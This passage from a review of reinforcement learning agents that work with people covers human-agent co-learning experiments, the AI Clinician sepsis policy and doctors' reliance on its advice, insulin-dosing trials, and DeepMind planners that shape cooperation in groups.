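The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, scaled by α. If the actions were discrete, one with probability 0.5 would earn a bonus of 0.69α, and one with probability 0.05 would earn 3.0α. The agent therefore keeps trying alternatives until one is clearly better. Like DQN, SAC reuses stored past steps, which saves the human partner's time.

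In a pilot, ten people each trained a new agent for 15 trials of up to 40 seconds, which took about half an hour including pauses for extra learning from stored steps. They then played ten trials with their agent and ten with a human expert who took over the agent's axis. Five people scored significantly worse with the agent than with the expert. The other five showed no significant difference, though ten trials with each partner could easily be too few to detect one. The five who did worse with their agent had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps, so their agents had little early success to learn from.

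The main study had seven participants. Each started with a copy of an agent that an expert had trained for about 15 minutes, and played 80 trials with it in less than an hour. The agent updated its policy after every trial, using only the steps from the last five trials.

### Playing with someone else's agent

Shafti and colleagues then stopped the agents from learning and had each participant play ten trials with their own agent, ten with each of four agents that other people had trained, and ten more with their own. Participants did not know that their own agent was included.

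Three participants did consistently well with their own agents but significantly worse with one pilot participant's agent. Three others did better with that agent than with their own. One of the weakest players matched the best scores in the study when paired with a different pilot participant's agent. Poor results with one's own agent were therefore not simply due to a lack of skill.

The researchers also fed about 1.3 million combinations of ball and tray positions and speeds to every agent and compared the outputs. People tended to do better with agents that behaved like their own. Shafti and colleagues conclude that each agent came to represent how its trainer plays. Skill could explain part of this pattern, since good players may train good agents, and good agents may resemble each other. The strongest players did badly with the pilot agent, which is better evidence of personal habits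 because skill alone should have helped them there too.

The results from seven people show that a person and an agent can learn to solve the maze together within an hour, and that a different agent can help a struggling player. The sample is too small to show how often either happens. Three of the seven did consistently well with their own agents, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 10% to 82% (95% interval). Each person trained only one agent, so an agent's peculiarities might reflect its trainer's style or just chance in training.

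### Separating the person's learning from the agent's

When both partners learn, a better score may come from the person, the agent or habits that work only between the two of them. Let S(h, a) be the average score of person h with agent a, and let 0 and 1 mark each of them before and after training:

total gain = S(h₁, a₁) − S(h₀, a₀)

person's part = S(h₁, a₀) − S(h₀, a₀)

agent's part = S(h₀, a₁) − S(h₀, a₀)

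shared habits = total gain − person's part − agent's part

Suppose a person and an agent win 1 game in 10 before training and 9 in 10 after. The trained person wins 3 with the untrained agent, and a beginner wins 4 with the trained agent. Of the 8 extra wins, the person's learning accounts for 2, the agent's learning for 3, and their shared habits for the remaining 3.

Researchers can measure how much the person contributed to the team's improvement by saving a copy of the agent at the start and pairing the person with it again at the end. To measure the agent's contribution, they can freeze the trained agent and pair it with new people, because the original person is no longer a beginner. Swapping agents among trained people shows whether their habits suit only their own partner. Having another group practise with an agent that does not learn shows how much the team improves through the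 person's learning alone.

### Starting from an expert's agent

If early success matters so much, it should help if the agent starts with an expert's knowledge. Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022), in *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, tested this in a randomised experiment. A person and a SAC agent had 30 seconds to steer a robot arm to the centre of a 20-centimetre square and slow it down. The person controlled the arm's acceleration along one axis and the agent controlled it along the other.

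Every pair played 150 games, starting with ten in which the agent moved at random. Training and test games then alternated in batches of ten. In one group, the agent learned from scratch. In the other, it sometimes used the policy of an agent that one of the researchers had trained. The probability of this was 70% in the first training game and fell by one percentage point per game, to almost zero by the 70th. (A caption gives the fall as ten points per game, which would have brought the probability to zero after seven games.) In test games, both groups' agents used only what they had learned themselves.

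By the end, pairs with the expert's help won almost all of their test games, while pairs without it won fewer than two in ten on average. The researchers also report that the help cut training time from 73.1 to 33.7 minutes. This largely reflects the same result, because a game ended as soon as the pair won. The longest possible total was 150 × 30 seconds, or 75 minutes, so the pairs without help ran out of time in nearly every game.

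However, an agent could learn from scratch if its partner was good enough. An expert and such an agent won five of the ten games in which the agent moved at random, and all ten in each later test batch. One of the 17 recruits also happened to win three games in the first training batch and had 25 wins after 40 games, while the next best in that group had five. Tsitos and Dagioglou excluded this person as an outlier, leaving eight people in each group. The exclusion makes the help look somewhat more valuable and removes a useful example of how much early luck can improve a pair's results.

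People with the expert's help rated the teamwork as more fluent and the robot as a better teammate, but they did not trust it significantly more, and trust was neutral to low in both groups. With eight people per group, the study could detect only a large difference. Both groups felt that their play had improved, even though one group hardly ever won. That group may have become better at controlling its axis without winning more, because the agent played poorly. Repeating the ten games with the random agent at the end would have tested this.

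Reusing an expert's policy may also impose the expert's habits on a new partner. Koutrintzes, Spatharis and Dagioglou (2024), in *Human-Aware Design for Transferring Knowledge During Human-AI Co-Learning*, describe a trade-off between helping new pairs perform well from the start and letting them develop their own way of playing. This freedom matters more in the maze, which allows many ways to tilt the tray, than in a task with three keys.

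### Newer robot studies

People may also deliberately teach an agent that keeps learning. In *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning* (van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues, 2024), six students practised receiving an object from a robot hand for four ten-minute sessions. The robot used Q-learning with very few states and actions, so it could learn from 20 to 30 attempts per session. Two students said they had tried to train the robot rather than simply succeed. One refused to let an attempt succeed unless the robot let go of the object. The other began failing on purpose in the last session, after realising that the robot learned by trial and error.

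To compare how fast the two partners learned, the researchers recorded who caused each failure. The deliberate failures distorted this measure by raising the student's share of the blame and making the robot seem to be catching up. Most pairs did not improve their success rate over the 40 minutes.

*One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can improve with a partner that doesn't learn. Its 44 participants wore a robotic hand that decided when to grasp a tool. The hand's policies were fixed and had been trained on human demonstrations rather than by RL. Over three trials, the average time to complete five household tasks fell from 306 to 235 seconds, or 23%. People used a different policy in each trial, but the researchers balanced the order, so the improvement must come mainly from the people. A similar gain with a learning agent would therefore not by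 itself show that the agent's learning had helped.

The table shows which comparisons each study made.

| Study | People analysed | Agent learned with the person | Test with frozen agent | Agents swapped between people | Practice with fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafti and colleagues | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tsitos and Dagioglou | 16 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| van Zoelen and colleagues | 6 | Yes | No | No | No |
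| Koczy and colleagues | 44 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three studies with learning agents tested practised people with the original agent or beginners with the trained agent, so their results don't show how much of a pair's improvement came from the person and how much from the agent. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) avoids this problem by using an agent that doesn't learn while working with people. The agent adds its force to the operator's. The researchers train it with a simulated operator and freeze it before real operators test it.

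### Preparing an agent for people who adapt

*NestRL* tries to keep some of the benefits of mutual adaptation with a frozen agent. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. They train the agent in stages:

1. At level 0, they write three simple partners by hand, each of which always makes the same salad.
2. At level 1, they train agents with these fixed partners. The agents can't know in advance which salad their partner will make, so they learn to wait and follow. They committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes.
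3. At level 2, they freeze ten level-1 agents and train the final agent with them. Because these partners tend to wait, the final agent learns to lead. With new level-1 partners, it committed first in 79.6% of episodes.

Training two adaptive agents together would be simpler, but, like self-play, it leads to conventions that other partners don't share. Agents trained that way succeeded every time with their training partner but only 19% of the time with others. Freezing each level before training the next is meant to prevent this.

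The final agent's policy is fixed, but it can still adjust to a partner because its network carries a summary of recent play from one episode to the next. In simulation with unfamiliar adaptive partners, it succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% for the same kind of network trained only with level-0 partners. The training scheme also raised the average success rate of all five rival designs. One of them, PACE, which learns to identify its partner, rose from 56% to 83%.

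Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) first presented the method in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* with simulated partners only, and added a human study later. In that study, 25 people played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, in balanced order. Pairs with the NestRL agent delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE (p = 0.024). The simulations suggest that PACE scored lower because it had trained with fixed partners, but the human comparison would have been clearer with a PACE agent trained the new way.

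People also found the work easier with the NestRL agent. Their average ratings on seven-point scales were lower for mental demand (4.90 compared with 6.06), feeling rushed (4.92 compared with 6.64) and frustration (4.32 compared with 6.24). These ratings are surprisingly high for a short keyboard game, so the differences between the agents are more informative than the ratings themselves. People rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive, at 4.42 compared with 2.56.

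Success rose over the five episodes of a round with the NestRL agent but stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the difference in trend was significant (p = 0.008). Everyone played with both agents, so general practice cannot easily explain the difference. The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But the agent had learned to choose a salad early, and people may instead have learned to follow it. They had a reason to, since they earned a bonus for each round in which all five salads were delivered.

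An agent can lead well without any training in the game. GPT-6.1, a language model, succeeded in 89% of episodes with simulated partners that could make every salad. When each partner could make only some of the recipes, it succeeded in 33%, while a NestRL agent trained for that situation reached 77%. People in the human study could make all three salads, so following the agent would have been enough to succeed. Clearing the agent's memory after every episode would show who was adapting, because any improvement across episodes would then have to come from the person.

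## Intensive care: doctors advised by a learned treatment policy

In intensive care, the agent recommends a treatment and a doctor decides what the patient receives, whereas in most of the experiments described so far the agent acted directly. Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or far too little of either can kill the patient. However, the best doses for a particular patient are unknown, and doctors who see the same patient prescribe very different amounts.

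### How the AI Clinician learned doses from records

The best-known agent for this task is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). No hospital could let an agent learn by trying out doses on very ill patients. The AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors had already done, an approach called offline RL. The records covered 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, and the researchers turned them into a policy in five steps:

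1. **States.** They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar conditions, and each group became a state.
2. **Actions.** They sorted fluid doses into five levels (none, and four equally common ranges) and did the same for vasopressors. This gave 25 combinations.
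3. **Transitions.** For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and one who died earned −100. The discount factor was 0.99.
5. **Policy.** Starting from a random policy, the algorithm calculated the value of every state, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until nothing changed.

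Suppose a low dose in some state leads to a condition worth 70 in 80% of cases and to one worth −40 in the other 20%. The low dose's value is then 0.99 × (0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 40) = 47.5. If a high dose leads to the same two conditions in 60% and 40% of cases, its value is 25.7. The policy therefore recommends the low dose.

On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time.

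### Why the policy may not work on new patients

A doctor may give more vasopressor to a patient who looks worse than the recorded numbers suggest. If such patients die more often, the higher dose looks harmful in the data the algorithm learns from. This problem is realistic because doctors use information that the records lack. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive care clinicians advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Eleven said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example with an ultrasound scan.

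It is also hard to check a new policy against old records, because they do not show what would have happened under different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

probability that the policy gives this dose ÷ probability that doctors give this dose

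For this calculation, the policy gave its recommended dose 99% of the time and other doses 1% of the time. If 24 other doses share that 1% equally, a patient who received the recommended dose gets about 2,400 times as much weight for that step as a patient who received another equally common dose. After several steps, a few patients can determine the result.

The published values suggest that this happened. In the second set of hospitals, the doctors' treatment had a median value of 56.9 and the policy 84.5. Because of discounting, survival at the end of a full 72-hour record (18 steps) is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 at the start, and death is worth −84.3. If a share p of such patients survives, the value is 84.3 × (2p − 1). The doctors' 56.9 corresponds to 84% survival, which fits the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to 100% survival. Allowing for shorter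 records would lower that by a few percentage points, but changing two treatments could hardly save nearly everyone with sepsis. The estimate probably depends on a few survivors with very large weights.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that deaths were least common when doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended, but this does not establish that the doses saved lives. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026), a study of RL in another disease, warns that patients whose treatment agrees with a learned policy may be better managed in other ways. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier medical work with offline RL often used strategies that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

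### How far advice moves a prescription

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how doses from the AI Clinician's learned policy affect doctors' prescriptions. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 patient cases, the first four for practice, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. In some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw either what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each, so the researchers could compare what different doctors prescribed for the same patient under different conditions.

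The table shows the average absolute difference from the doses that doctors chose with patient data alone.

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | p | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice clearly changed prescriptions, but probably by less than these figures. An absolute difference counts both increases and decreases as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors also produces a positive number. For example, the 70 ml difference for other doctors' doses could not be distinguished from no effect.

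Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their state. From this, a doctor could see why the system grouped the patient with certain others, but not why the recommended dose was good for that group. Several doctors also said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

Doctors' opinions of the system did not match how they used it. They rated its explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but neither these ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. When asked how likely they were to use such a system, senior doctors averaged 2.16 out of 5 and doctors in training 2.55, although its advice had just influenced their prescriptions.

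In a 2023 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors thought aloud while treating four patients, one without AI and three with increasingly detailed advice. The researchers chose cases in which the policy disagreed with common practice. The doctors chose the same direction of change as the AI for both treatments in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. Doctors again rated the advice as more useful when it came with explanations, but they did not agree with it more often.

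Half of the participants modified the advice by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or postponing part of the treatment. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it. Some of the resistance came from the way the AI Clinician divides doses into equally common ranges. Because most four-hour periods involve little fluid, one of its levels was only 75 ml over four hours. One participant said of this dose, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her".

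Advice may also lead doctors to depart from their usual choice without adopting the recommended one. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most senior doctors in the study chose, compared with 50% with AI. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the majority, six fully matched the AI's advice. The drop was not statistically significant, and each condition included only 24 decisions.

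### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Neither experiment could show whether doctors followed the right advice, because nobody knew the correct doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* by writing the advice themselves. They told 38 intensive care doctors that the advice came from an AI that had done well on past records. Some of the advice was safe, and some recommended extreme overdoses or underdoses that independent specialists considered inappropriate.

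Each doctor saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. They prescribed doses before and after seeing the advice, then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases where doctors did not stop the AI but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but the experiment did not test this. Doctors had also asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice. Without a senior opinion, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The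 researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to catch.

Each doctor also faced one unsafe case in which the nurse tried three times to change their mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

Doctors can refuse to let a machine give a dose and still move their own prescription towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this movement as

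influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give, similar influence caused a larger change. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.01 mcg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice.

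The same group's *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check. Among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 from the safe advice and 0.30 from the unsafe advice. If the shifts were all towards the advice, doctors moved 20% of the way after safe advice (0.01 ÷ 0.05) and 21% after unsafe advice (0.08 ÷ 0.38). The doctors who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would reduce the danger if a senior colleague was available.

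The eye-tracking results also give little evidence that explanations help doctors catch errors. The AI screen showed four kinds of explanation. Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations compared with 704), but nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase for the explanations. Doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful, a mismatch between ratings and behaviour that also appeared in the 2023 experiment.

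### Influence, appropriate reliance and benefit

Advice has influence if doctors move the dose towards it. Their reliance is appropriate if they do this when the advice is good but not when it is poor. The advice is beneficial if patients do better. A change to a system can increase influence while making reliance less appropriate.

Suppose a system gives good advice on six patients and poor advice on four. The table compares a plain display with a more persuasive one.

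| | Good advice followed | Poor advice followed | Influence | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 30% | 3 + 4 = 7 of 10 |
| Persuasive display | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 80% | 5 + 1 = 6 of 10 |

The effect on patients depends on how much each decision matters. If following good advice shortens a hospital stay by one day and following poor advice lengthens it by two, the plain display saves three days in total and the persuasive one adds one day. If following poor advice adds only a quarter of a day, the persuasive display saves 4.25 days and is the better choice, even though doctors make fewer appropriate decisions with it.

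*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measured both the influence of advice and the quality of decisions. The advice came from a model that learned from records without RL. It found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Using weighted importance sampling, the study estimated that this advice was better overall than the doctors' actual treatment, but in two kinds of complex case its advantage was significantly smaller and may have disappeared.

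The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's output, had rated every treatment option in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so by this measure the physicians did not rely on the advice selectively.

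Physicians who received the AI's advice chose an optimal treatment, meaning one with the experts' highest rating, 56.3% of the time, although always following the advice would have achieved only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar option, such as the recommended fluid with a different level of vasopressor support. These options were optimal much more often than choices further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI made physicians reconsider the case. But physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore provides good evidence that doctors can improve on poor advice, but not that they make better decisions with this advice than without it.

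Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid made the optimal choice 42.9% of the time, less often than those who saw one recommendation. The researchers had expected less direct advice from the AI to make doctors reason more independently.

### Trials that measured patients' health

This research has not yet established any benefit to patients with sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that existing evaluations had either studied the AI's output alone or measured whether clinicians accepted it, without accounting for its quality. Trials of insulin dosing have gone further, partly because blood sugar responds within hours and is easy to measure.

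Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an agent on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. The agent practised dosing on a simulated patient, a network trained to predict how blood sugar would respond to treatment. It also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a familiar range. In a trial with 16 patients, average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the agent's advice. Hospital care with regular insulin adjustments would probably have lowered blood sugar anyway.

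*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial that provides the missing comparison. For five days, 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals received insulin doses either recommended by an AI and reviewed each morning by doctors, or chosen by senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target range for blood sugar, compared with 73.6% in the specialist group. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's standard for being no worse than specialist care, which allowed a shortfall of up to 6 points, but it does not show that the AI was better. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar, and five days is too short to measure long-term complications of diabetes.

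Ying and colleagues describe their system as AI-based. It probably developed from Wang and colleagues' RL agent, since the two teams share several members and the trial followed an earlier proof-of-concept study. The label "AI-assisted" alone would not show that the system uses RL. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review that includes this trial, notes that the term covers many computational methods.

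Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The advice may not have influenced them much, because an agent that has partly learned to imitate doctors will often recommend what they would have prescribed anyway. Measuring its influence would have required doctors to write down a dose before seeing the advice, as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulation. Doctors rejected only eight recommendations, so the trial also provides almost no evidence about whether they can recognise bad advice.

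Other recent work has not yet reached this stage. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) reports that an RL agent's insulin doses compared well with those of senior clinicians, but it estimates the benefit from past records. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026), an agent advised patients directly on pelvic floor exercises after prostate surgery. Its reward depended on whether patients completed their exercises and kept to a steady routine, and did not include reduced leakage. The researchers chose this reward for safety and because symptoms change slowly. An agent trained this way learns to influence what patients do, but whether their symptoms improve depends on whether it recommends the right exercises.

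## Agents that organise groups of people

A social planner is an agent that sets the conditions for a whole group, such as who is linked to whom or how much each person receives, without taking part itself. Two experiments from Google DeepMind tested planners trained with RL. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti et al., 2023) describes a planner that suggested which players should be linked. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar et al., 2025) describes one that divided a shared resource among people who could give some of it back. Both games are social dilemmas because each player can gain by leaving the giving to others.

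### Training on simulated groups

Both teams followed the same four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game under simple rules.
2. They built simulated players that behaved like the people in the records.
3. They trained the planner with RL on groups of simulated players.
4. They tested the trained planner on new people, who played for real money.

In the third step, each training run of the link planner lasted up to 50 million rounds. Human groups took an average of 26.5 minutes to play a 15-round session, so 50 million rounds with them would take about 170 years of back-to-back sessions.

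The simulated players can be simple or complex. McKee and colleagues used a formula for the probability p that a player cooperates after the first round:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × neighbours + β₂ × cooperating neighbours + β₃ × share of neighbours cooperating + disposition

The player cooperates half the time if the right-hand side adds up to 0, and 73% of the time if it adds up to 1. Each simulated player had its own randomly drawn disposition, and the researchers fitted the other numbers to their records. Koster and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 537 recorded games. Each network used the planner's offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool to predict what share of an offer a person would give back. The networks also had a memory of the game so far.

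### A planner that recommends links

In the link game, 16 people play 15 rounds without knowing how many rounds there will be. In each round, a player either cooperates with all of their neighbours in the network or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs 0.05 units of capital per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. A player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 0.30. They gain the full 0.30 if they defect, but only 0.10 if they cooperate, because cooperating with four neighbours costs 0.20.

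After each round, the planner received the full network and every player's latest choice. It could recommend making or breaking any link, and the players decided whether to accept. Its reward combined the players' capital with a measure of recommendation quality. Each link to a cooperator added a net 0.05 to the group's capital, so the reward favoured both cooperation and many links among cooperators.

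McKee and colleagues compared the learned planner with three others. One never changed the network. Another picked 30% of all possible pairs at random each round and recommended making or breaking their links. The third followed a rule that first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other.

| Planner | Groups | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
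| No changes | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Isolating defectors | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

Across all conditions, 69.5% of people cooperated at the start. Cooperation then declined under the first three planners and rose under the learned one (p = 0.007). Most of the 35-point gap between the learned planner and the fixed network therefore comes from preventing a decline.

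The paper's abstract reports 384 people in 24 groups for earlier strategies that separate defectors from cooperators. That total includes the groups with random recommendations, presumably because people in earlier experiments who were given random chances to change their links had clustered with others who behaved like them. Only 11 groups had a planner that deliberately isolated defectors.

### A conciliatory strategy

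To find out what the planner had learned, the researchers counted its recommendations for each kind of pair.

| Latest choices | Recommends a link where there is none | Recommends breaking an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | almost never | almost always |

The agent recommended fewer links between defectors and cooperators later in the game. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. Defectors ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory because defectors keep their contact with cooperators.

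Researchers had usually said that isolation works by making defecting unprofitable. That explanation fails here because defectors' average payoff never fell below cooperators'. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. The cost of cooperating may matter too. A player with ten neighbours gives up 0.50 by cooperating, while a player with three gives up 0.15, so the planner lowered this cost for the people least inclined to cooperate.

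Counting recommendations might still miss the part of the network's calculations that produced the result, so the researchers turned the pattern into a simple rule that used only the players' latest choices and the round number. For a link between a cooperator and a defector, the rule recommended a break with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 224 new people in 14 groups, it performed about as well as the learned planner and clearly better than the other three.

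The learned planner also created unusually dense networks, which might have been enough to raise cooperation. To test this, the researchers built one planner that made a similar number of links regardless of who had cooperated, and another that made as many links as it could. Cooperation fell under both, especially sharply under the second. These follow-up tests are strong evidence that the pattern of recommendations raised cooperation.

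It is less certain that conciliation generally works better than isolation. The isolating rule came from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), where it did much better. There, simple programs inside the network offered people the chance to cut a link with a defector, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over 30 rounds. When other programs only offered people new links to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%.

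The failure is consistent with McKee and colleagues' results, because those programs never suggested breaking a link, so cooperators could accumulate defectors as neighbours. The success of isolation is harder to reconcile with their results, but the two versions of isolation differed in several ways, including the length of the game and the presence of programs that always cooperated. McKee and colleagues' planner beat one version of isolation, which may not have been the best.

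### A planner that divides a shared pool

In Koster and colleagues' game, four people depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner divides some or all of the pool among them. Each person keeps part of their offer as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%:

new pool = the smaller of 200 and (old pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned)

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows one round as players saw it. The four players received 50 units each and returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grew to 58.8, so the pool lost over two thirds of its value.

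To keep the pool the same size, the group has to return 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%, of what it receives. From a full pool, the four players could then keep a total of about 57 units per round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds, compared with 200 if they kept everything immediately.

The researchers compared the learned planner with simple rules of the form

offer = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (own last return ÷ everyone's last return)

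With w at 1, everyone gets the same. With w at 0, offers are proportional to what people returned in the previous round, and w at 0.5 gives a mixture. After the round in the example, the three rules would make these offers:

| Player's last return | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

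Equal offers reward free riding. A player who returns 10 units adds 14 to the pool, but their next offer rises by only 3.5. Proportional offers reward returning, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and never receive an offer again.

The learned planner had no fixed formula. It received the previous offers and returns and the size of the pool, and its reward was the total all players kept over 40 rounds. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule and another 40 under the planner. The equality results use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and, in a group of four, 0.75 when one person earns everything.

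| Planner | Pool lasted 40 rounds | All four still taking part | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that total earnings were about 150% higher under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group with the planner would earn more than a randomly chosen group with the proportional rule about 71% of the time. The low Gini coefficients for the equal and mixed rules are not a sign of success, since most of those groups used up the pool and nobody earned much.

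The planner did better because it combined two results that the simple rules achieved only separately. The pool survived about as often as under the proportional rule, and all four people stayed in the game slightly more often than under the mixed rule. Even so, in nearly two thirds of the groups, at least one person was receiving nothing by the end.

### Putting the learned rule into words

The planner made more equal offers when the pool was large and favoured people who had returned a lot when it was small. To check that the size of the pool caused this, the researchers gave the planner false pool sizes in simulated games. When the reported size was a tenth of the true one, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule, and they became more equal as the reported size grew. When people returned little, the planner also tended to exclude them for only one to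 five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues think the generous offers coaxed people into returning more, because offers were more closely related to people's returns in the same round than to their returns in earlier rounds. This evidence is weak because nobody can return more than they receive, so larger offers would be followed by larger returns even if everyone always gave back the same share.

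The researchers then wrote a rule that people could understand. It uses the same formula for offers, but w now depends on the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it gave simulated players the highest total earnings. The rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. With 150 units in the pool, w is 0.002, and a person who returned nothing last time gets less than a tenth of a unit. With 190 units, w is 0.32 and the same person gets about 15, which is enough to take part again.

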